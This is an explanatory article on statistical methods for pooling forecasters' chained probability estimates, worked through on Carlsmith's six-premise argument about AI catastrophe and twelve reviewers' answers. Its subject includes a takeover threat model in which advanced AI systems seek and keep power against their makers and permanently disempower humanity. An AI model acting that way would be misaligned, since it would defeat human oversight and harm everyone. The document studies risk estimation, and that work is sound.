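# How several forecasters' premise-by-premise estimates of AI catastrophe were combined

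## How a chain of probabilities can be pooled, and why the order matters

People who estimate the risk from artificial intelligence often state it as one percentage, the chance that AI brings about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. There are no past cases to count, so some researchers split the event into steps. They write down a series of claims that would together amount to the catastrophe (people build AI systems of a certain power, those systems escape their makers' control, and so on), give each claim a probability assuming all the earlier claims are true, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known chain of this kind in 2021, with six steps, and his reviewers then gave their own probabilities for the steps.

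Each step in such a chain is a premise. Multiplying one forecaster's premise probabilities together gives that forecaster's multiplied-through estimate. When several people fill in the same chain, someone has to combine their answers into a headline number, the single probability that people will remember from the exercise. Several defensible methods can produce very different headline numbers from the same answers.

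### Multiplying along a chain

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, and a 50% chance that the umpires call off a village cricket match if it rains. The chance that both happen is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). It holds for any number of steps, even if the steps depend on one another, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps being true.

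Forgetting the condition can cause a large error. Suppose the umpires also have a 5% chance of calling off the match in dry weather, because of a waterlogged pitch. Their overall chance of calling it off is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. A forecaster who multiplied 0.4 by that 0.23 would put "rain and no match" at about 9%, less than half the correct 20%. Critics who accuse chain estimates of a "multiple-stage fallacy" suspect that forecasters make roughly this mistake at step after step and end up with estimates that are far too low.

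### Four rules for merging answers

Now take one question and five forecasters, who answer 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

| Rule | Procedure | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities, divide by their number | (0.1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 60) / 5 = 15.4% |
| Median | Put the answers in order, take the middle one | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each probability p into odds p/(1−p), multiply the n odds, take the n-th root, turn the result back into a probability | Fifth root of 0.0010 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.045, which is 4.3% |
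| Trimming | Drop the most extreme answers, then combine the rest by one of the other rules | Without 0.1% and 60%, the mean is (2 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.7% |

The choice of pooling rule matters much less when estimates are near the middle of the scale than when they are small and scattered, as they usually are in AI risk. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, use the example of three climate experts who estimate 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, use three epidemiologists who estimate 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives 49%, and the median is 60%.

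The methods give different results because they are sensitive to different answers. In the five-person panel, the 60% forecaster supplies 12 of the 15.4 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. If the lowest forecaster moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 15.42% to 15.40%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 4.3% to 1.7% and the median stays at 5%. A forecaster who answers exactly zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever the others answer, so Dietrich and List define geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero. Their version takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possible outcome and then rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds.

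Forecasters also combine pooling rules. Samotsvety Forecasting (2022), a team that published a month-ahead forecast of nuclear risk in March 2022, removed its lowest and highest answers because they were so extreme, then pooled the rest by the geometric mean of odds. Applying this method to the five answers above gives 4.7%.

Elkin and Pettigrew say that no single strategy works for every occasion. Dietrich and List think the arithmetic mean is defensible as a fair procedure but weak as a way to find the truth. They favour geometric pooling when everyone has the same information, partly because the result is then the same whether the group learns a new fact before or after pooling. In AI risk, the dispute over which mean is right intensified in 2022 around a headline figure of 1.6%.

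### The two orders

Pooling a chain of probabilities also requires choosing when to multiply, a choice that is easy to make without noticing. One can pool the premises, combining all the forecasters' answers to each premise and then multiplying the combined values. The alternative is to pool the results, multiplying each forecaster's own answers first and then combining the products.

Suppose forecaster A assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two premises, and forecaster B assigns 0.1 to each. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81 for A and 0.01 for B.

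Pooling the results by the arithmetic mean gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41%. Pooling the premises by the same rule gives 0.5 for each premise, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Under the geometric mean of odds, A's product has odds of 4.26 and B's has odds of 0.0101. The square root of 4.26 × 0.0101 is 0.208, and 0.208 / 1.208 is about 17%. Pooling the premises by the geometric mean of odds again gives 0.5 for each, because odds of 9 and 1/9 cancel, so the total is 25%. Pooling the results instead of the premises therefore raises the final probability under the arithmetic mean and lowers it under the geometric mean of odds.

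If A instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, and B gives 0.1 and 0.9, each premise has the same pair of answers as before, so pooling the premises still yields 25%. But A's and B's own products are both 9%, so the pooled estimate is nearly three times the probability of catastrophe they agree on.

What has changed is who gave which answer. Write x for a forecaster's answer to the first premise and y for the answer to the next, and write each as the panel's mean plus that person's deviation from it. Multiply the two out, average over the panel, and every term with a single deviation vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. This leaves

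mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y,

where the covariance is the average of the product of the two deviations. In the first panel A is 0.4 above the mean on both premises and B is 0.4 below on both, so the covariance is +0.16, and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. In the shuffled panel the deviations have opposite signs, the covariance is −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

This covariance is in how estimates for different premises vary together across forecasters. The conditional probabilities already account for dependence between the events, and the panel's answers can covary even if every forecaster conditions perfectly. If pessimists tend to be pessimistic at every step, the covariance between estimates for any two premises is positive, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the premises gives a lower probability than taking the arithmetic mean of the forecasters' final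 results.

Multiplying the mean premise estimates always gives the same result as averaging the products from every combination of the forecasters' answers, including combinations that no forecaster gave. With two forecasters and two premises, there are four combinations: A's answers to both premises, B's answers to both, A's first with B's second, and B's first with A's second. In the first panel, their products are 0.81, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.25.

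The pooled first premise is 0.5, so the pooled second premise would have to be 0.82 for the chain rule to give 41%. That is the average of the two forecasters' second answers, weighted by the probability each gave to the first premise (0.9 for A, 0.1 for B). The weighting makes some sense because, if the first premise came true, A's forecast would have been the more accurate one so far, and A's view of the next step would deserve more attention. A plain average of the conditional answers gives equal weight to B, who thought the first premise would probably not come true.

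The gap between pooling methods grows quickly as the chain gets longer. If A gives each of six premises a probability of 0.9 and B gives each 0.1, A's product is 53% and B's is one in a million. The arithmetic mean of those two results is 27%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.1%. Pooling each premise first and then multiplying gives just under 2%.

### Medians, and a rule for which the order makes no difference

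Using medians does not avoid the problem, because the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might answer 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, in some order, on each of two premises. Both medians are 0.5, so their product is 25%. If the forecasters' pairs of answers are (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1), the products are 45%, 45% and 1%, with a median of 45%. If the pairs are (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9), the products are 5%, 5% and 81%, with a median of 5%. The covariance is about 0.053 in both cases, and the mean of the products is about 30%. Positive covariance therefore does not determine whether the product of the medians is too high or too low.

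The order makes no difference under one rule, the plain geometric mean of the probabilities, without odds or rescaling. For the original A and B, it gives 0.3 on each premise and hence 9% for the chain, and the geometric mean of 0.81 and 0.01 is also 9%. But applying the same rule to the probability that the catastrophe does not happen gives the geometric mean of 0.19 and 0.99, which is 0.43, and 0.09 and 0.43 do not add up to one. Rescaling them so that they do makes the answer a proper probability, 0.09 / 0.52 or 17%, which is again the geometric mean of odds, but it also makes the order matter.

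### Which order has the better claim

The two orders also gave different results with real survey data. Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities, to model how travellers find their way through an airport. It had 49 variables, and 99 survey respondents supplied numbers for it. Averaging the respondents' answers at each variable first and then running the network once put the probability of effective wayfinding at 80.6%. Running 99 separate networks and averaging the results put it at 75.2%. For good "human factors", such as low spatial anxiety, the figures were 80.3% and 70.8%. These gaps are modest, but the probabilities were all in the upper part of the scale.

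Farr and colleagues describe pooling the inputs first as the more common and quicker practice. Their main objection to it is that the averaged numbers don't reflect any one respondent's view of how things fit together. Pooling the inputs also hides the spread of the final answers. Their main objection to pooling the results is the work of running a network for every respondent, which matters little when the network is only a short chain of probabilities.

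The case for pooling the premises is philosophical. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, defend a "premise-based approach", in which a group first settles its probabilities for the basic claims and lets those constrain the rest. They point out that agreement on a compound claim can be "spurious", because people may share the conclusion without agreeing on any of the premises. The shuffled panel is an example. A thinks the first step nearly certain and the next one nearly impossible, B thinks the reverse, and they both arrive at 9% by coincidence. It is hard to say that such a group has a settled view worth preserving. Pooling the premises also lets an organiser give a hardware specialist more weight on a premise about computing and less on a premise about politics.

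Still, this defence is strongest when forecasters' errors on different premises are largely unrelated. If one underlying attitude drives all of a person's answers, most of the hybrids introduced by pooling the premises don't reflect realistic views, and pooling the results seems the more faithful summary.

### The direct estimate

Both orders assume that a forecaster's overall probability equals the product of their premise estimates. One can check this by asking each forecaster for the overall probability, called a direct estimate, which may differ from the product. Suppose A, whose premises multiply to 81%, gives a direct estimate of 60%, and B, whose premises multiply to 1%, gives 5%. The mean of the direct estimates is 32.5%, compared with 41% from pooling the products and 25% from multiplying the pooled premises.

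If the direct question covers routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, a forecaster's direct estimate should be higher than the product of the chain's probabilities. If the two describe exactly the same event but differ, the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, meaning they cannot all hold together, and whoever pools the estimates has to decide whether to repair them before or after combining forecasters.

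The result can also depend on whether probabilities that don't sum to one are corrected before or after pooling. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two epidemiologists. Amira gives 0.5 to a flu pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to its absence, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Scaling each pair proportionally to sum to one puts Amira at 83% and Benito at 25% for a pandemic, with a mean of 54%. Averaging the raw numbers first gives 0.35 for and 0.35 against, which scales up to 50%. Pettigrew proves that the discrepancy disappears if the correction method matches the pooling rule. Adding the same amount to each of a person's probabilities matches the arithmetic mean, and multiplying them all by the same factor matches geometric pooling.

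## Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' answers, 2021–2023

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report assigns a probability to each step of an argument that people had mostly discussed without numbers. According to the argument, a capable AI system with an objective has a reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. If the objective is not the one its makers intended, the system may take power from people and work against anyone who tries to take it back.

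Carlsmith's report concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith makes six claims about these systems, all with a deadline of 2070. The short names below come from the questionnaire his reviewers later filled in.

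| Premise | Claim, assuming all the rows above it are true | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
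| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He left out other AI disasters, such as people misusing systems that obey them.

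Carlsmith took the timelines figure from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He left a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false, to cover the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do most of the work and there will be little need for APS systems. He found alignment difficulty hard to judge because the premise is a comparison. He thought it would be very hard to remove every tendency to seek power, but he also expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. He expected smaller accidents to come before any high-impact failure, and the premise about such failures requires that people responded badly to those accidents. He put disempowerment at only 40% even after a trillion dollars of damage, because that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the loss of all human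 control.

Carlsmith's central estimate of the total moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that it was now above 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Increases of at most 12 points in each of the first five answers, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to bring the total to 10.4%, though this calculation is not Carlsmith's own revision.

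### The reviewers and the form they filled in

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft. Carlsmith (2021) published their answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021 and added to the post until October 2023. The post now covers twelve reviewers. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Nate Soares was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and Eli Lifland belongs to the Samotsvety forecasting team. The other named reviewers are Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed the draft anonymously. An economist sent a review but did not want it published in this format.

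In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy had approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report in either direction. It wanted to see how thoughtful people from other backgrounds would react, and it also sent an open invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. When a commenter noted the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that their reaction had not been the priority. The reviewers were therefore not a sample of any population, and any pooled number from them depends partly on how many optimists and pessimists Open Philanthropy sought out.

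Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form sent to reviewers, asks about each premise separately and spells out the earlier premises as conditions. It asks only for rough probabilities that give "a loose sense" of the reviewer's attitude to each claim. After the last premise, the form gives Carlsmith's six numbers, his 5% total and his range, which runs from about 0.1% if all the answers are low to about 40% if they are all high. The form then asks for the reviewer's own overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true".

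Reviewers could therefore see Carlsmith's answer to the overall question when they gave their own, and could calculate theirs by multiplying the numbers they had just written down. Garfinkel did this, and his entire reply was "My answers imply a probability of .4%."

The reviewers also answered at different times. Aschenbrenner's copy of the form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), is dated 10 August. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, after he had at least doubled his own estimate.

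### Twelve rows

The table below follows the one in the post, with rows sorted by stated overall answer. The last column, which is not in the post, is calculated from the published premise estimates.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% | 77% from three premises |
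| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for reference | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% | 1.7% from five premises |
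| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99%, perhaps >0.99% | 50% | no answer | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | not computable |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The post gives no mean, median or other pooled figure for these twelve people. The only aggregates in it are medians from a separate group of 21 superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, whom Carlsmith added in October 2023.

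Soares's overall estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's, and most of that gap comes from two of Thorstad's answers. He thought power-seeking systems would almost certainly not be much easier to build than safe ones, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment and kept his other answers, his product would be 0.7%. Thorstad gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to APS systems by 2070.

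Wallace and Anonymous 1 both give an overall answer of 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thinks APS systems will probably not arrive by 2070, but he is nearly certain that they will cause large failures if they do arrive and prove hard to align. Anonymous 1 thinks the systems will very likely arrive by then and will probably be hard to align, but expects warnings and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Dietrich and List call this kind of agreement spurious. Pooling the overall answers counts 2% twice, whereas pooling the premises combines Wallace's 95% on high-impact failures with Anonymous 1's 90% on timelines, although neither reviewer holds both views.

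Several rows are hard to combine for practical reasons. Wallace, for example, gave no estimate for the catastrophe premise. Someone combining the estimates can leave out his whole row, leave him out of that premise only, or fill the gap with another reviewer's number. Filling the gap changes the result little, because most reviewers gave that premise between 70% and 98%, but leaving out his row removes the lowest timelines estimate in the table.

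Anonymous 2's answers are harder to pool. One is blank and four are inequalities, and Carlsmith notes that the timelines answer could mean either above 99% or above 0.99%. He also wonders whether the reviewer misread the catastrophe premise, which is about how likely disempowerment would be to count as a catastrophe if it happened. The reviewer's answer, "far below 0.1%", is very odd for that probability but natural for the overall chance of catastrophe. The number a pooler enters for this answer matters mainly under the geometric mean of odds.

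Soares answered the three-step version in the report's appendix, which merges premises, so those answers don't fit the table's columns. His 95% on alignment difficulty, for example, is conditional on timelines alone, whereas everyone else also assumed strong incentives. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also makes a quick attempt at all six premises, giving 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He says his real probability is higher than the product of either set. A premise-by-premise pool that includes Soares has to use the six-premise numbers, which he trusts less than his three-step answers.

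Kokotajlo answered every premise, and his answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He attributed the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. The overall column is labelled "not necessarily calculated from previous premises". For the other eight reviewers with complete rows, the overall estimate is within rounding or a few tenths of a point of the product of their premises, so the column contains mostly products and at least one direct estimate.

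### The quarrel over the six steps

Carlsmith had raised the problem in his report. He noted that forecasters may not fully assume the earlier premises, and that they may avoid very high probabilities, so that each added premise lowers the total. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound.

Soares worried that the premise-by-premise format had mostly produced Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near 50%, so n steps multiply to about 1 in 2^n. That gives 1.6% (1 in 64) for six premises and 12.5% (1 in 8) for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

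The reviewers' answers are compatible with this suspicion. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise, and 39 of those 54 answers fall between 15% and 80%. But people who didn't know would answer the same way, so the count doesn't show whether the reviewers were timid or honestly uncertain.

Carlsmith's appendix was partly an attempt to check whether the six-premise format had biased his estimate. He rewrote the argument with three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones (35%), and that the misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5% he got from six premises. If the format alone had set his answers, the shorter version should have come out nearer 12.5%. But he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he was already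 used to thinking in six steps. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias, which seems right, so the agreement between the two versions is little evidence that 5% is correct.

He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid this catastrophe. APS systems might not become feasible (35%). If they do, alignment might not be much harder (65%). If it is, the systems might still not disempower anyone (80%). The chance of at least one of these is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.8, or 95%.

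Soares replied that this changes nothing, because hedged answers to a list of escape routes push the chance of survival up just as hedged answers to a list of dangers push the chance of catastrophe down. Six escape routes at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He wanted Carlsmith to try a list of things that must all go right. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy, and a research culture that approaches the problem seriously and competently. A cautious person might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers but used them to show that similarly moderate answers can yield either a small risk or a large one, depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires every condition to hold.

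Lifland had a related complaint. Good board game players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of victory, and he thought people should reason about AI in the same way. A low estimate of the risk feels natural if the question is whether some particular group of systems takes over, but less natural if the question is whether the world reaches a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy a dangerous system, because one reckless developer is enough to prevent that. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought "win conditions" in the wider sense would bring in human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI, which were outside the scope of his report.

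Carlsmith replied that Soares's 22.5% chance of survival holds only if humanity needs to meet all three requirements, and he thought the probability of that was clearly below 100%. People might survive a short timeline, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This objection seems right. Soares's list leaves out some of the ways people could survive, so 22.5% is a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

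Carlsmith's six premises leave out some of the risk from AI. Soares mentioned systems that people deploy by accident, and a general category of strange violations of one premise or another. Lifland gave 30% for the six-premise route and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that comes about through AI. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that he didn't think the missing power-seeking scenarios came close to half of the total risk. If so, correcting for them would less than double his 5%, leaving it far below Soares's 77%, so most of their disagreement has to be about the premises themselves.

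The harder issue is correlation. Soares's example of the fallacy was the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidential nomination, which Silver broke into stages. Trump got through all of them. Soares argued that a candidate who survives the early stages probably has some underlying strength that will carry him through the later ones, so the later conditional probabilities should be close to 1. Similarly, if the first few steps of an argument written in advance come true, the writer probably understood something about how events would unfold, and the remaining steps deserve more confidence.

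Carlsmith accepted this point in his replies and said he had been thinking about raising his probability for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI might be closer to worlds of total defeat than he had assumed. But he did not accept that long chains of premises are a mistake in general. He argued that some claims are conjunctive, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is the right way to treat such a claim. The skill lies in splitting an argument into premises whose uncertainties are separate, and in making any hidden factor that drives several steps a premise of its own.

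The reviews suggest a good candidate for such a factor, "warning shots", which are alarming but survivable failures that make governments and companies change course. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism in the debate depends on them, and that there were many ways not to get suitable ones. Nanda separately asked for them to be a variable of their own. Warning shots affect both Carlsmith's high-impact failures premise and his disempowerment premise, so a forecaster who is unsure about them may lower both estimates to allow for them.

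On the other side, a commenter on the draft pointed out that good geopolitical forecasters often use this sort of decomposition, because people tend to overrate the chance that a suggestive event leads to a dramatic one, and going through the intermediate steps lowers their estimates. Carlsmith similarly warns in the report that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Neither side tested its claim on questions with known answers, so although the direction of the bias is plausible, its size is a guess.

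In the discussion of the reviews, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised by how small his 0.4% estimate was and would have predicted something closer to "a couple percent". He was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased him downwards, but he also thought the argument might really be highly conjunctive. Carlsmith said that he was sympathetic to the idea too and was thinking about how to address it.

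### What the objection does to a pooled number

Pooling cannot remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If a reviewer puts each of the six premises at nine-tenths of its correct value, the product is 47% too low. If every reviewer does this, the mean and median of their products are also 47% too low. Taking the mean or median for each premise first and then multiplying gives the same shortfall.

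Soares's argument about correlation does bear on the order of pooling, though. Thorstad put disempowerment at 0.5% and Kokotajlo put it at 95%, and a plain average of the answers to that premise weights them equally. But the question assumes that the earlier premises hold, including that alignment is difficult, which Thorstad had given a 0.1% chance. Multiplying each forecaster's first four answers gives the chance that those premises all hold, which is about 1 in 22,000 for Thorstad and 47% for Kokotajlo. If those premises held, Kokotajlo would have the better record, and the arithmetic mean of the final results accordingly gives his 95% more weight, as it did for forecaster A in the two-premise example. Carlsmith came close to the same thought when he told Soares that his best candidate for a hidden common factor was the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, "is right about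 stuff".

Another reason to pool reviewers' final results rather than their estimates for each premise is that the premises are vague. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to separate high-impact failures from disempowerment, since a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a ruined company, and he would rather have skipped the damage premise. A reviewer who pictures something terrifying will rate such damage unlikely but disempowerment after it likely, and one who pictures a crash will do the reverse. Anonymous 1 gave 10% and 90% for the two premises, which makes 9% for the pair, and Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%, which makes 13%. Averaging each premise first and then multiplying gives 21%, higher than either reviewer's result. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, but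 a single reviewer can at least keep to one interpretation throughout.

The cleanest response to Soares would be to pool direct estimates of the overall probability, but the table has few of them. The three people known to have compared the product of their premise estimates with a separate overall judgement all found the product lower. It was 44% against 65% for Kokotajlo, 0.4% against perhaps 2% for Garfinkel, and 69% against something above 77% for Soares. These three chose to mention the difference, and the other nine may have noticed none. Carlsmith's later version of the survey, for the superforecasters, added a question about this comparison. For the original reviewers, anyone who pools the overall column has to decide whether to count Garfinkel as 0.4% or 2% and Kokotajlo as 44% or 65% before choosing a rule for combining the estimates.

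## What the reviewers' table yields under different pooling rules

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Carlsmith published no pooled figure for them, so the pooled figures below are new calculations from the table in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Six reasonable ways of pooling the nine reviewers' estimates give overall probabilities of catastrophe from 1.3% to 11.2%.

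### Six numbers from nine people

To pool the results, start with each reviewer's own product. The odds column is there for the geometric mean of odds.

| Reviewer | Product of the six premises | The same as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 0.771 |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 0.429 |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 0.129 |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 0.0988 |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 0.0365 |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 0.0232 |
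| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.00523 |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.00407 |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00000022 |

The nine products of the premise probabilities sum to 100.7 percentage points, so their arithmetic mean is 11.2%. The median is Tarsney's 3.5%. The nine odds multiply to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, so their geometric mean is 0.01367, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3%.

To pool the premises, combine the nine answers to each question first, then multiply down the column.

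| Premise | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean weighted by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 65% | 63.8% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 80% | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 52.2% | 65% | 39.1% | 61.6% |
| High-impact failures | 57.6% | 63% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 50% | 48.8% | 73.7% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 90% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
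| Product of the column | 5.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 11.2% |

The last column averages the reviewers' answers to each premise, weighting each answer by the probability that reviewer gave to all the earlier premises together. Multiplying these weighted means gives the mean of the products, 11.2%, so comparing them with the plain means shows which premises make that total differ from the product of the plain means.

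### Why the mean of the products is double the product of the means

The disempowerment premise contributes more to the gap than any other. Kokotajlo's answers imply a 47% chance that the first four premises all hold, and Lifland's imply 39%, so together they have 59% of the total weight on this premise. They answered 95% and 80% respectively. Thorstad answered 0.5%, but he has almost no weight because his earlier answers imply only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that the first four premises all hold. Weighting therefore raises the mean answer from 53% to 74%.

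Reviewers who gave a high estimate for one premise tended to give high estimates for the others. Of the fifteen pairs of premises, twelve are positively correlated across the nine reviewers. The strongest correlation, 0.91, is between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and it is still 0.86 without Thorstad. Timelines and incentives are negatively correlated (−0.43) because Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel expected slow progress but strong incentives, while Thorstad and Anonymous 1 expected faster progress and weaker incentives. After two premises, the mean of the reviewers' own products (39.7%) is therefore slightly below the product of the two means (41.6%). The mean of the products is higher than the product of the means after three premises (24.4% against 21.7%) and after five (11.9% against 6.7%).

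The choice between 5.6% and 11.2% depends on how one interprets the 0.91. The 5.6% is the average over all 531,441 possible combinations of the nine reviewers' answers to six questions, but only nine of those combinations are a reviewer's actual answers. Many of the rest pair Thorstad's view of alignment with Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment, or the reverse, which seems a poor description of the disagreement. A reviewer who thinks it will be hard to build systems that don't seek power has an obvious reason to think power-seeking systems will also be hard to stop. But a general habit of giving gloomy answers would produce the same pattern, and nine reviewers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

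### Why the medians disagree

Multiplying the median estimates for each premise gives 9.6%, but only three of the nine reviewers have individual estimates whose product is that high. The median of the nine reviewers' products is 3.5%.

Most reviewers gave at least one low answer, but low answers are in the minority on every premise. Tarsney, Anonymous 1, Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad have the five lowest products, and each gave an answer of 40% or lower, but on different premises. No premise has more than three such answers, so every premise's median is 50% or more. Anonymous 1 is the clearest case, with five answers of 50% or more and one of 10%, on high-impact failures, which brings the product down to 2.3%. Taking each premise's median removes that 10%, along with most of the other reviewers' main reasons for optimism.

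Reporting 9.6% as the view of a typical reviewer is therefore misleading, because the typical reviewer has a specific objection that multiplying the median estimates for each premise leaves out.

### Why the geometric means disagree

The geometric mean of odds gives 4.6% when applied to each premise before multiplying and 1.3% when applied to the reviewers' products. The high answers explain the difference. Kokotajlo, Nanda and Thorstad all put the catastrophe premise at 98%, or odds of 49, and each of those answers raises the pooled odds by the same factor as a 2% answer would lower them. After multiplication, no reviewer is above 44%, so all nine odds are below 1 and none offsets Thorstad's low estimate.

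The geometric mean of the probabilities is 1.2%, whether one pools each premise and then multiplies or multiplies each reviewer's premises and then pools. The rise to 4.6% therefore comes entirely from pooling odds on the individual premises, which gives high answers more weight.

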